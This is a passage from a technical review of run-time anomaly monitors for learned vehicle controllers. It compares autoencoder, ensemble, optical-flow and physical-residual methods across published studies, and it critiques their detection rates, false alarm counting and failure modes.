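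The test used only DAVE-2 and had three parts. The first reused the severe weather and darkness from the SelfOracle study. The second had milder rain, fog and snow at fixed intensities. In the third, 20 deliberately damaged versions of the network, with faults such as mislabelled training data, drove in sunshine. The three parts produced 349 failures, two-thirds of them by the damaged networks. The researchers looked at one-second windows between one and three seconds before each failure and counted an alarm if the highest score in the window exceeded the 5% threshold.

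Averaged over the three parts, the ThirdEye version that scores changes in the map detected 99% of failures with 44% precision, while SelfOracle detected 86% with 31% precision. In mild weather, SelfOracle detected slightly more failures than ThirdEye (98% against 96%). The gap was largest on the damaged networks, where ThirdEye detected every failure and SelfOracle detected 74%. In one example, a damaged network missed a right-hand bend and drove off the road. ThirdEye's score jumped a few seconds earlier, but SelfOracle's reconstruction error rose only once the camera showed grass, because every image until then had been familiar.

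The way false alarms were counted may make these results look better than they are. According to the description of the method, the false alarms come from three sunny laps driven by the undamaged network. A monitor that stayed in alarm whenever a damaged network was driving would then detect every failure without adding any false alarms. ThirdEye may partly be detecting that a different network is driving. The results section describes precision as measured in anomalous conditions, which seems to contradict the description of the method, and neither passage gives a false alarm rate.

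There is also an oddity in the comparison with SelfOracle. The study ranks monitors by the F3 score, a weighted harmonic mean of precision P and detection rate R that gives detection nine times the weight:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

SelfOracle's reported results in severe weather are a precision of 23%, a detection rate of 87% and an F3 score of 33%, but the F3 formula gives 68% for that precision and detection rate. Averaging over separate weather conditions could explain a small difference but is unlikely to explain one this large. If the score were 68%, ThirdEye's overall lead would shrink from 28 points to about 16.

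### Deep ensembles

Another way to find out whether a network is unsure is to ask several of them. A deep ensemble consists of N networks with the same design and the same training data but different random starting weights. For each image, the car can use their average steering angle, ȳ, and the monitor scores how far they disagree:

score = (1/N) Σ (fₙ(x) − ȳ)²

Training has pushed all N networks towards the same answer on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, where their answers tend to scatter. If five networks return 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2.5 degrees, the score is 0.2, whereas answers of −4, 1, 6, 10 and 2 degrees give a score of 22.4. The method fails when all the networks make the same mistake, which is a real possibility because they learned from the same data.

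Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with fewer resources because it needs only one network. It runs that network many times on the same image, each time with a random selection of units switched off, and uses the variance of the outputs as its score.

Grewal and colleagues compared network ensembles and dropout with SelfOracle and ThirdEye on the recordings from the ThirdEye study, this time counting 265 failures. Across all three parts of the recordings, an ensemble of five networks detected 94% of failures with 78% precision, and an ensemble of fifty detected the same share with 96% precision. The best dropout setting detected 92% with 37% precision, SelfOracle 79% with 60%, and ThirdEye 88% with 24%.

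SelfOracle did best in severe weather, where it detected 95% of failures with 72% precision. The ensemble of five detected every failure there, but its precision was 42% and its F3 score was 87%, compared with SelfOracle's 92%. An autoencoder is good at detecting images that look very different from its training data, as images in severe weather do. In milder weather, SelfOracle's precision was 44%, compared with 91% for the ensemble. On the damaged networks, SelfOracle detected 57% of failures and the ensemble detected 92%.

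The ensembles were also fast. On an ordinary processor, an ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and one of fifty took 17.7, while SelfOracle took 12.8. ThirdEye was about 100 times slower than the ensembles because it computes its map from many noisy copies of each image.

These percentages are probably too favourable, because each method uses the threshold that worked best on the test data. The false alarms again come from three sunny laps, which last less than 40 minutes judging by the 2020 recordings. Even a monitor that raised none in that time could have a true rate of four or five false alarms an hour.

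The ensembles scored images recorded while another network drove, so they did not drive the car either. This matters most for the damaged networks, where the score seems to measure how much a group of undamaged networks disagreed about images from a car that a damaged network was steering off the road. That disagreement may be a useful signal, but it is not the damaged network's own uncertainty.

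Such rankings are fragile, and the order of ThirdEye and SelfOracle reversed between the 2022 and 2024 studies. In 2022, ThirdEye had an overall F3 score of 85% and SelfOracle 57%. In 2024, on recordings from the same collection, ThirdEye had 66% and SelfOracle 75%. Grewal and colleagues had matched the length of each window to the actual frame rate, where the earlier study used 15 frames throughout, and had allowed SelfOracle a stricter threshold. Neither change altered the monitors themselves. The advantage of ensembles over SelfOracle in mild weather and on damaged networks is large enough that it would probably survive another change of this kind.

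### Unusual motion

Most of these monitors score one image at a time, but some hazards are visible only in motion. Feng and colleagues trained a VAE on optical flow computed from seven consecutive frames, with separate encoders for horizontal and vertical motion. Their score is the sum of how far each encoder's latent code diverges from its reference distribution. The monitor therefore doesn't need to reconstruct anything after training.

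The basic motion monitor was tested on simulated video in which a car or pedestrian suddenly appeared in the lane, a vehicle ahead crashed, or the gap to it closed rapidly. With the threshold set to detect 95% of the unusual samples, the monitor's precision was 48%. A version of Cai and Koutsoukos's reconstruction score reached 40% on the same video. The motion monitor's precision rose to 83% with a different distance measure and a reference distribution fitted to the motion in the training data. In simulated rain, the basic motion monitor had a precision of 96%, compared with 63% for the reconstruction score.

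The motion monitor also performed better when the scenery changed. Feng and colleagues trained monitors on real city video and tested them on simulated video, and vice versa. The motion monitor's area under the ROC curve fell by at most 0.064. For the two older methods, the area was near or below 0.5 in six of eight such tests. Optical flow discards most of the colour and texture that distinguish one city from another, whereas an image autoencoder has to learn them.

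The full monitor was slow on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, taking about half a second per result. A reduced version with an accelerator chip took 58 milliseconds but compared only two frames at a time. In tests on simulated video after training on real video, this reduction lowered precision for unusual motion from 79% to 37%, even before compression for the chip.

### Comparing the figures

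The table collects the main results. "Altered" means changed light or weather, and a dash means that the study gives no false alarm rate.

| System | Condition to detect | Unit | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and colleagues, SelfOracle, 5% setting | Misbehaviour in altered conditions | 3-second window | 77% | 11.9% altered, 4.6% sunny | 28% |
| Stocco and colleagues, SelfOracle, 1% setting | Same | 3-second window | 56% | 5.2% altered, 0.2% sunny | 32% |
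| *DeepGuard*, VAE, 5% setting | Same, new recordings | Window before misbehaviour | 84% | 12.0% altered | 35% |
| Stocco and colleagues, ThirdEye | Misbehaviour in altered conditions or with damaged networks | 1-second window | 99% | – | 44% |
| Stocco and colleagues, SelfOracle re-run | Same | 1-second window | 86% | – | 31% |
| Grewal and colleagues, five networks | Same, windows redefined | 1-second window | 94% | – | 78% |
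| Grewal and colleagues, SelfOracle re-run | Same, windows redefined | 1-second window | 79% | – | 60% |
| Grewal and colleagues, ThirdEye re-run | Same, windows redefined | 1-second window | 88% | – | 24% |
| Feng and colleagues, basic motion monitor | Unusual motion | Seven-frame sample | 95% (fixed) | – | 48% |
| Feng and colleagues, image reconstruction | Unusual motion | Single frame | 95% (fixed) | – | 40% |

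Only rows from the same study can be compared directly. The *DeepGuard* row is close to the first row, which suggests that the SelfOracle result is repeatable but does not show an improvement. Precision is the least comparable measure across studies because it depends on how many normal windows each test included. SelfOracle's precision ranges from 28% to 60% in the table with essentially the same autoencoder.

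### Real roads and recent work

None of these five studies tested its monitor in a moving vehicle. Pomerleau did so in 1992, but he reported a correlation with steering error over a quarter of a mile, which does not give a false alarm rate. Cai and Koutsoukos tested their 2020 detectors only in a simulator and added recordings from real roads in their 2022 extension. Feng and colleagues used such recordings for part of their work. Recordings can show whether a monitor reacts to real images, but the recorded car cannot respond to an alarm. Grewal and colleagues list tests on physical vehicles as a next step.

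Recent research has moved towards larger networks that plan a path from several cameras and monitors that learn from labelled failures. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to learn which directions in a planning network's internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the map precede a serious failure. On the planner DriveTransformer, the monitor had an area under the ROC curve of 0.833 for failures within two seconds, compared with 0.715 for a check on whether successive outputs agree. It added under 3% to the computing time.

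*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* questions the benefit of giving a monitor access to the network's internal features. The monitors were tested on identifying frames in which the planner VAD would choose a path far from the one a driver took. A monitor that used VAD's internal features had an area under the curve of 0.868. One that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned trajectory, with no camera images, had 0.924. Both monitors were trained on examples of failure, while an autoencoder for reconstruction is trained on nominal driving, so the result does not carry over directly to reconstruction-based monitors. But it suggests that a few vehicle signals can contain much of the information needed to predict a bad plan.

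## What is known about monitors that read vehicle states and commands?

Nobody seems to have published a test of a reconstruction-based monitor on a state-tracking controller, so its error rates on such controllers are unknown. The same gap appears in the 2025 review by Hodge and colleagues, which lists autoencoders that monitor driving images, optical flow and combined signals, but describes the run-time monitors for reinforcement learning (in which a network learns by trial and error) as a mix of filters and wrappers.

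The closest method is an autoencoder detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors in reinforcement learning. The autoencoder can reconstruct a single state, a transition between states or features of a longer window. Engineers could apply it to a learned steering controller with little change.

*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest system, a monitor for a learned controller that follows waypoints. The monitor uses theorem proving and reachability analysis instead of reconstruction. Reachability analysis calculates the states a vehicle could enter within a given time.

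The other evidence comes from test rigs, a drone, a shuttle, an electric motor and the movements of other road users. None of it gives an error rate for a trajectory controller, but it shows what changes when a monitor reads a few physical signals instead of an image.

### Fewer signals and known relations

Monitors that read vehicle states and commands need much less computation than those that read camera images. In a fully connected autoencoder, the number of multiplications in the first and last layers is proportional to the number of inputs. With the same number of hidden units, those layers need about 200 times fewer multiplications for a two-second window of 200 numbers than for a SelfOracle camera image of 39,600.

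A small input also has less redundancy for the autoencoder to learn. The correcting network in *NeuroDOB*, for example, reads only five numbers. If the car is not sliding sideways, its speed v links two of them, the heading error ψ and the rate of change of the lateral error e:

rate of change of e = v · sin ψ

Few other relations between the signals hold at a single instant. More hold over a time window, because each rate must match the change in its signal and the yaw rate must follow the steering. A sensor fault or a skid breaks these relations, but a car that is two metres off its path and moving normally does not, so the monitor would need a separate limit on lateral error.

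Autoencoders can detect broken relations between signals well. In *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation via Denoising Autoencoders*, Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026) recorded hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real control units operate a simulated vehicle. They recorded 15 signals from a petrol car and 17 from an electric one, 100 times a second. They trained a denoising autoencoder on healthy runs, then injected faults into signals such as pedal position, steering, engine speed and battery voltage. The autoencoder had a detection rate of 99.2% and a precision of 94.1% for the petrol car, and 95.7% and 99.7% for the electric car.

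The paper does not give a false alarm rate, but the share of faulty windows, π, would determine it:

false alarm rate = detection rate × (1 − precision)/precision × π/(1 − π)

If half the test windows were faulty, 6.2% of healthy windows would trigger false alarms for the petrol car and 0.3% for the electric one. The paper also lists a "mean error" that it describes as a reconstruction error, but every value equals one minus the F1 score, so it doesn't show how clearly the monitor's scores separated healthy from faulty windows.

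This test differs considerably from monitoring a trajectory controller, because it involved no learned controller and the abnormality was a corrupted signal in an otherwise familiar drive. Some faults also seem to have been large, since two labels suggest a battery signal multiplied by 3 and a pedal signal multiplied by 5. Abboush and colleagues designed the system to help engineers analyse test recordings. Its second stage, a language model that names the fault, takes 3 to 7 seconds per window.

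Directly checking a known physical relation may work better than using a learned score. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* monitors the position, speed and orientation of other road users in nuScenes, a dataset of real drives with two readings per second. Its encoder learns to predict the features of hidden readings instead of reconstructing them, and an outlier detector scores the features of each tracked object. The paper created artificial anomalies by adding about 5 m/s to one speed reading per object.

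The learned monitor detected 23.4% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate and 52.9% at a 5% rate. When its outlier detector was run on the raw signals instead, it detected 1.0% and 5.2%, no better than chance. To detect 95% of the anomalies, the learned monitor had to raise false alarms on 52.8% of normal objects.

A jump of 5 m/s in half a second implies an acceleration of 10 m/s², more than the roughly 8.3 m/s² that tyres can supply on dry asphalt. The altered speed is also inconsistent with the distance the object moved. Simply checking the acceleration, or comparing the speed with the distance moved, might therefore have caught most of these anomalies, depending on how noisy the tracked speeds were. The study's baselines did not include either check.

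Physical checks are less useful when an abnormal movement is smooth and plausible. *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (Jiao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studied small changes to another vehicle's recorded path that an attacker designs to mislead a forecasting network. The paper's autoencoder reconstructs the last two seconds of movement from features that also describe the road map and nearby vehicles. Of the ten numbers in its latent code, three represent the intention to go straight, left or right, one represents the time gap to the vehicle ahead, and six have no assigned meaning.

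Jiao and colleagues' detector reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 to 0.83 on one dataset and 0.77 to 0.79 on another, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for a standard outlier detector on the raw trajectories. At a threshold that detected 80% of the altered trajectories, the reported F1 scores imply a precision of about 40% to 55%. Jiao and colleagues observed other vehicles from outside, without their steering commands, and tested deliberate attacks instead of unfamiliar conditions. Still, their results suggest that motion signals alone may not be enough and that a monitor may also need context, which for a trajectory controller would be the curvature and planned speed of the reference path.

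### The controller's errors return as inputs

A state-tracking controller's output changes the lateral and heading errors that it reads next. This feedback can hide a small fault. Suppose the steering actuator adds a constant error b to every command, and the controller steers back towards the path in proportion to the lateral error, with gain k. On a straight road, the car settles where the correction cancels the fault:

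k · e = b, so e = b/k

With a steering fault of 0.1 degrees and a gain of 2 degrees per metre, the car drives steadily 5 centimetres off its path. A monitor that reads only tracking errors would probably miss such a small offset. Also reading commands and yaw rate gives a monitor better evidence, because the controller constantly commands 0.1 degrees of steering while the car goes straight. If the learned controller itself produces the error, this mismatch disappears, because the command is zero on the straight road and only the 5-centimetre offset remains.

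Errors accumulate if the controller fails to correct them. At 20 m/s, a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase and an uncorrected steering error of 0.1 degrees drifts about 0.13 metres in one second, 0.5 metres in two and 1.2 metres in three. The inputs become unusual only as the car drifts from its path, so a monitor that reads them may react too late to keep the car in its lane.

Feedback also makes the monitor specific to one version of the controller. A new network that steers more smoothly, or cuts corners slightly more, produces a different distribution of tracking errors on the same roads. Engineers would have to recalibrate the threshold, and perhaps retrain the autoencoder, after each update. Recordings of human driving would not be enough to set the threshold.

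Commands can also reveal errors that arise before the controller. *AI-Enabled Low-Level Signal Anomaly Detection in Virtualized Electronic Architectures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a monitor between a vehicle's controller and its actuators. The researchers tested it in 400 simulated overtaking manoeuvres with an autonomous shuttle. They trained an LSTM classifier to recognise localisation errors, which make the vehicle steer as if it were somewhere else. The classifier reads only steering, throttle and their rates of change, 20 times a second. It labels each frame as normal, a warning (more than 1.0 metre of disagreement about the vehicle's position) or an error (more than 1.5 metres).

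On 80 manoeuvres kept out of training, the classifier detected 98.63% of error frames, with a false alarm rate of 0.032% per frame. It recognised only 2 of 14 warning frames, so it gave little reliable notice before an error became severe. It detected all seven main error episodes. Under a stricter count that splits interrupted episodes, it detected seven of nine, and the two it missed lasted ten frames and one frame. It detected errors an average of 0.036 seconds after the disagreement passed 1.5 metres, excluding those it missed.

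The low false alarm rate comes from about 34 minutes of normal driving, in which roughly 13 frames raised false alarms, equivalent to about 23 frames per hour. More importantly, the classifier learned from labelled examples of the same failure in the same manoeuvre. An autoencoder trained only on nominal data would not have that advantage, but the classifier might miss a kind of failure absent from its training data.

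The proposed design also includes fixed rules, such as limits on steering rate and a ban on braking and accelerating at once. It combines the learned score f with the rule score g:

M = α·f + (1 − α)·g, with α between 0 and 1

The reported results are for the classifier alone, so the benefit of the rules is unknown. A weighted sum also lets a low learned score offset a clear rule violation, so a command that breaks a physical limit should probably raise an alarm by itself.

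Feedback also makes a fault harder to locate. In one of Abboush and colleagues' urban examples, a fault in the accelerator-pedal signal changed the throttle signal more than it changed the pedal signal. The signal with the largest reconstruction error may therefore not be the faulty one.

### Rare but legitimate manoeuvres

Emergency braking and sharp swerves are rare in ordinary driving data, but they can be the right action for a controller. The road may look much the same in a camera image during such a manoeuvre, but braking, yaw rate and steering reach extreme values together, so the reconstruction error for a window of vehicle signals is likely to rise.

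Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, found this problem in simulated drones. Their autoencoder monitors the heading commands of a conventional obstacle-avoidance program, using 25 values from each five-second window. They trained it on windows followed by 50 seconds in which the drone stayed more than 3 metres from obstacles. They subtracted the average heading from each window, so that flying north and flying east looked alike. They also removed the jump from 180 to −180 degrees, which would make a 10-degree turn from 175 to −175 look like a 350-degree turn.

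Planned turns at waypoints and changes of flight mode still produced sudden peaks in reconstruction error. The researchers therefore averaged the error over four overlapping windows, which together span 12.5 seconds. Most nominal windows had errors below 0.05, and the largest error was 0.4. After inspecting this distribution, they set the threshold at 0.3.

Three people labelled each test flight as erratic or steady, and as unsafe or safe. The table shows how well the same alarms matched each set of labels, counting each flight as one case.

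| Test set | Condition to detect | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 189 flights | Erratic flight | 27 of 32 (84%) | 3 of 157 (1.9%) | 90% |
| 189 flights | Unsafe flight | 13 of 25 (52%) | 17 of 164 (10.4%) | 43% |
| 542 flights | Erratic flight | 155 of 166 (93%) | 7 of 376 (1.9%) | 96% |
| 542 flights | Unsafe flight | 120 of 138 (87%) | 42 of 404 (10.4%) | 74% |

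The monitor was good at detecting erratic behaviour, but many erratic flights ended safely. In 9 of the 25 unsafe flights in the smaller set, the drone flew steadily along a dangerous path. The monitor raised a false alarm in 10.4% of safe flights. Flights lasted a little over two minutes on average, so this is nearly three false alarms per hour of flying.

On average, the first alarm came 42 to 50 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle. A car would probably get less warning. A drone can hover and turn while its software looks for a route, which produces a long erratic pattern. A car at 20 m/s, however, travels 250 metres in the 12.5 seconds over which this monitor averages.

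A white paper from the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), describes a learned network inside an electric motor's control loop. The network estimates the motor's rotor angle from currents and voltages, and a conventional controller uses the estimate to regulate speed and torque. The network therefore replaces a sensor rather than the controller.

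They tested four OOD detectors, none of which uses reconstruction. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the training average, accounting for correlations between signals. The diagonal distance is a lighter version. The other two estimate how common similar inputs were in training, one with smooth density curves and the other with histograms. The table gives the approximate share of samples each detector flagged.

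| Condition | Intended response | Mahalanobis | Diagonal | Density curves | Histograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest constant offset | Alarm | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Strongest random noise | Alarm | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |
| Longest time shift | Alarm | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| Strongest gain error | No alarm | 60% | 18% | 78% | 83% |
| Load within the accepted range | No alarm | up to 45% | up to 35% | up to 75% | up to 90% |

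Every detector flagged the gain error, which multiplies the signals by a constant, more often than the constant offset. According to the white paper's table of intended responses, the network could tolerate the gain error, while the offset could harm its estimate, but another passage counts strong gain errors as harmful too. The load results are clearer, because the detectors raised many alarms within a range of loads where they should have raised none.

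These results are also somewhat optimistic, because Scholz and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each detector and disturbance, which is impossible in operation. They conclude that no single detector is sufficient and recommend adding system-level checks. The Mahalanobis distance is closely related to reconstruction by principal components, so a simple autoencoder could plausibly have similar trouble with unusual loads.

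The mix of manoeuvres in a test can also make a monitor look better than it is. The camera-free monitor of Advani and colleagues reads 24 numbers describing the car's motion, navigation instruction (such as turning left) and planned path. Its area under the ROC curve for detecting frames with a large path error or a new collision was 0.753 without the planned path, 0.815 without the car's motion and 0.900 with both. This supports monitoring states and intended actions together.

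The same inputs gave an area of 0.922 for detecting planned headings more than 10 degrees from the human driver's. The navigation instruction alone gave 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, every monitor was close to guessing. The monitors had largely learned to recognise turns but could not tell good ones from bad. An autoencoder trained mostly on straight roads could appear successful for the same reason, so a fair test should report results separately for each kind of manoeuvre.

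Advani and colleagues used recorded drives, in which the planner's choices did not affect how the car moved, so their results do not include the feedback effects that matter for a trajectory controller.

### Residuals from a vehicle model

Control engineers conventionally detect faults by comparing a measurement with the prediction of a physical model. The difference is called a residual. For a car in a steady turn, a simple model predicts the yaw rate as

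predicted yaw rate = v·δ / (L + K·v²)

where v is the speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians, L is the wheelbase and K describes how much extra steering the car needs as lateral acceleration increases. The residual is the measured yaw rate minus this prediction, and the monitor raises an alarm when its size exceeds a threshold.

The car that enters a curve of 50-metre radius at 65 km/h needs a yaw rate of 0.36 rad/s to follow it, so the controller sets the steering angle for which the model predicts that value. On wet stone, the tyres can supply only about 4.9 m/s² of lateral acceleration, enough for a steady yaw rate of about 0.27 rad/s. As the front of the car slides outwards, the residual approaches −0.09 rad/s. The monitor can detect this without recordings of wet stone, though it too can do so only once the car begins to slide.

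An alarm based on a residual is easier to interpret than one based on a reconstruction error, because a residual has a physical unit and a direction. If left is positive, a negative residual in a left turn means the car is turning less than its steering should make it turn. Engineers can also derive part of the threshold from the known accuracy of the sensors.

The main weakness is the model. Tyre wear, cargo and banked roads change the vehicle's response, and this formula is inaccurate near the limits of grip and during quick steering. The threshold has to be high enough to allow for these errors, so the monitor can miss small faults. An autoencoder can learn much of this normal variation from data. Abboush and colleagues list the need for accurate models and expert knowledge as a drawback of model-based methods, but also note that learned fault classifiers generalise poorly to unseen conditions.

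The two methods also detect different problems. A yaw-rate residual compares the car's measured yaw rate with the rate expected from its steering, so it stays near zero when the car correctly executes a bad command from a learned controller. An autoencoder trained on a competent driver's commands can flag that command if its inputs include the reference path. The lateral error shows the same mistake only after the car has moved off the path.

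A learned model can replace the physical one in computing the residual. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) similarly compares a network's forecasts of other vehicles' movements with what happened, and looks for a lasting change in the distribution of the errors. *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025) uses a method from control engineering to estimate how reliable a trajectory forecasting network currently is. Neither paper monitors a vehicle's own controller.

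*OOD-RL-Bench* also includes an ensemble of learned models and uses their disagreement about the next state as the score. This score alone would help little on the wet curve, because the models would receive familiar speeds and steering angles and could all predict the same normal turn. The monitor would also have to compare their predictions with the measured yaw rate.

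## Why do the monitors miss dangerous inputs and flag harmless ones?

These monitors flag inputs that they rebuild poorly, so they miss dangerous inputs that are easy to rebuild and raise false alarms on harmless ones that are hard to rebuild. The causes of misses are clearest in experiments on small images of digits and objects, where researchers can study one cause at a time. Most of the evidence on false alarms comes from simulations of camera-steered cars.

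### Foreign inputs that the decoder rebuilds well

In the cornering example, the very sharp turn at (5, 5) scored zero despite being far outside the training data. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, found the same problem in images. They trained each autoencoder on images of one handwritten digit and tested it on all ten. The autoencoder trained on zeros rebuilt some other digits with less error than at least 48% of new zeros. Any threshold low enough to catch those digits would also flag about half of the zeros.

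Reconstruction error can also be low for inputs that fall between groups of training data. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on images of zeros and ones, then constructed an image that mixed features of both. Its error was 0.022, while the lowest error on any training image was 1.61. By analogy, a monitor trained on empty motorways and crowded city streets might accept a motorway with people walking on it.

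Ordinary testing can easily miss these regions. In Bouman and Heskes's experiments, the regions depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and some disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for them by decoding many latent codes and checking whether the autoencoder rebuilds the resulting images too well. A grid search is enough for a code of two numbers, but larger codes need an optimiser. A search that finds no such regions doesn't prove that there are none.

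Denouden and colleagues' repair adds a second score, the Mahalanobis distance between the input's latent code z and the training codes:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where μ is the mean of the training codes and Σ is their covariance matrix. With a one-number code, this is simply the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the training turns in the cornering example were spread evenly between −3 and 3, the sharp turn's code of 5 would be 2.9 standard deviations out, while no training turn would exceed 1.7. The combined score is

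score = α·D(z) + β·e(x)

where α and β are the reciprocals of each term's standard deviation on held-out familiar images, so that neither term dominates.

The paper reports a false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. This appears to be the share of familiar digits flagged when the monitor detects 95% of foreign ones, because the paper's precision–recall figures make sense only if foreign digits count as positive. Using the distance lowered the average rate over the ten digits from 42% to 31%. The rate fell for eight digits, but for fives it rose from 27% to 66%. The autoencoder for fives had a code of only two numbers, because the researchers chose each code size to suit plain reconstruction error. The distance could help much more with larger codes. For zeros with a 32-number code, it lowered the rate from 20% to 2%.

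Measuring distance from a single mean doesn't help when the training data is a mixture. Suppose daytime images have codes near −3 and night images have codes near 3. The mean is 0, so an input with a code of 0 has a distance of zero, smaller than that of any training image. Measuring the distance to the nearest cluster would fix this case, but not the case of foreign inputs whose codes lie among familiar ones. Bouman and Heskes describe another fix, adding a memory module to the autoencoder. The module limits reconstruction outside the training range but makes reconstruction much poorer in general.

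### Simple images and the likelihood paradox

A monitor could use a generative model to estimate how probable each input is and flag the improbable ones, instead of measuring reconstruction error. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a model that can compute exact likelihoods, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

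New photographs of the kind the model was trained on averaged 3.46 bits per value, while house numbers, which were not in its training data, averaged 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap comes to about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a typical house number a likelihood about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. VAEs and a third type of model, PixelCNN, showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs.

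For a restricted version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the mean and variance of the data. In a simpler example, an input x consists of 1,000 independent signals, each with a standard normal distribution. The log density of x is −||x||²/2 plus a constant, so it is highest when every signal is zero. But nearly all real inputs have ||x||² close to 1,000, and an all-zero input would practically never occur. An image with very little variation can therefore have a high likelihood even though it is completely unlike the training data.

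Reconstruction error has a similar weakness. Principal component analysis rebuilds the average of its training images without error, and the average of many road images is a featureless blur. Denouden and colleagues' results on digits also fit this pattern. With plain reconstruction error, detecting 95% of foreign digits meant flagging only 0.4% of ones but 99.8% of eights. Some foreign digits, presumably those with simple shapes, were easier to rebuild than almost any eight.

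Thick fog and darkness also remove detail from a camera image. This may be why the VAE in Kaur and colleagues' re-test did little better than chance in fog and at night, although they did not test that explanation.

One fix compares the input's likelihood with its likelihood under a second model trained on distorted images, so that the advantage of simple images largely cancels out. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) shows that this can fail under changes in brightness smaller than those a vehicle meets every day. For models trained on photographs and tested on house numbers, one version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.913 at normal brightness but 0.296 at one fifth of it. A version with a different distortion scored 0.995 on dark images but 0.312 at 1.8 times normal brightness. The paper's own method stayed between 0.807 and 0.965.

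A simpler safeguard would be to add a second, lower threshold and raise an alarm when the reconstruction error falls below it. This should catch blank or heavily fogged images, but it would also add false alarms on plain, empty roads.

### Small hazards in large images

Most pixels in a camera image matter little for steering or braking, but a plain reconstruction error weights them all equally. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an unexpected object covers 1% of the image. If the autoencoder reconstructs ordinary road in its place and each of those pixels is off by 0.5, the object adds only 0.0025 to the score (0.01 × 0.5²). In the Gamma example, ordinary scores had a standard deviation of about 0.010, so this increase would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Foliage that the autoencoder can't reconstruct sharply might add more than the object does.

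Cai and colleagues weight the error by what the network uses, as Cai and Koutsoukos did in their 2022 tests. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the prediction network and gives each pixel a relevance r according to its contribution to the output. The score becomes

||r · (x − x̂)||²

where x̂ is the reconstruction and the relevances sum to 1. They tested it on the simulated emergency braking system. They left all distances between 15 and 45 metres out of the training data and then ran 50 episodes that included them. The plain score missed 13 episodes at one alarm setting and 11 at another. The weighted score missed 3 and 2.

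The weighted score also produced more false alarms. In 50 ordinary episodes, with monitors trained on all distances, the plain score raised none and the weighted score raised 4 and 3. If the episodes lasted about seven seconds, as in Cai and Koutsoukos's earlier test, that is 30 to 40 false alarms an hour. Like Rausch and colleagues' score, the weighted score also misses whatever the network overlooks, such as a pedestrian whose pixels get little relevance.

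Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, don't score the reconstruction at all. They train a β-VAE, a VAE with β above 1, which encourages different latent variables to respond to different features of the scene. They then keep only the variables that respond most to features such as rain and brightness. For a variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence from a standard normal distribution is

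(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / 2

The monitor averages this over the selected variables and combines successive frames with a martingale and CUSUM.

In a test on a camera-steered car in CARLA, driving at only 0.5 m/s, the monitor had an F1 score of 97.0% with β = 1.4 and 5 of 30 variables selected. A network with β = 1 scored 95.8% with 5 selected variables and 85.9% with all 30, so much of the gain came from the selection. These scores are less impressive than they look, because about 60% of the test frames were out of distribution and an alarm on every frame would have scored about 75%. Selection also cut the computing time from about 380 to 75 milliseconds, just within the 77 milliseconds between frames. Reconstruction with an ordinary VAE took 53 milliseconds.

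This method can suggest the cause of an alarm. One latent variable responded mainly to rain and another to brightness. On an unfamiliar road, the main detector raised an alarm while those two stayed low, which correctly suggested that something else had changed. However, to select the variables, engineers need training scenes in which each feature varies, so the method suits foreseeable changes better than unexpected ones. In a first test on only 100 real street images, the monitor recognised 65 of the 70 out-of-distribution images. It missed the first five because it needs several frames to react.

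### Contaminated training data and familiar failures

An autoencoder also learns to rebuild any anomalies in its training data. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies that found this, and recorded driving has many possible sources of anomalies, such as an unnoticed dirty lens. Anomalies in the calibration set also raise the threshold. Suppose 2% of calibration frames show the dirty lens and have the highest scores. A threshold set for 1% false alarms then falls in the middle of those scores, so about half of similar frames will pass without an alarm. Engineers can reduce the problem by removing drives with sensor faults or emergency interventions, but any faults they haven't noticed will remain in the data.

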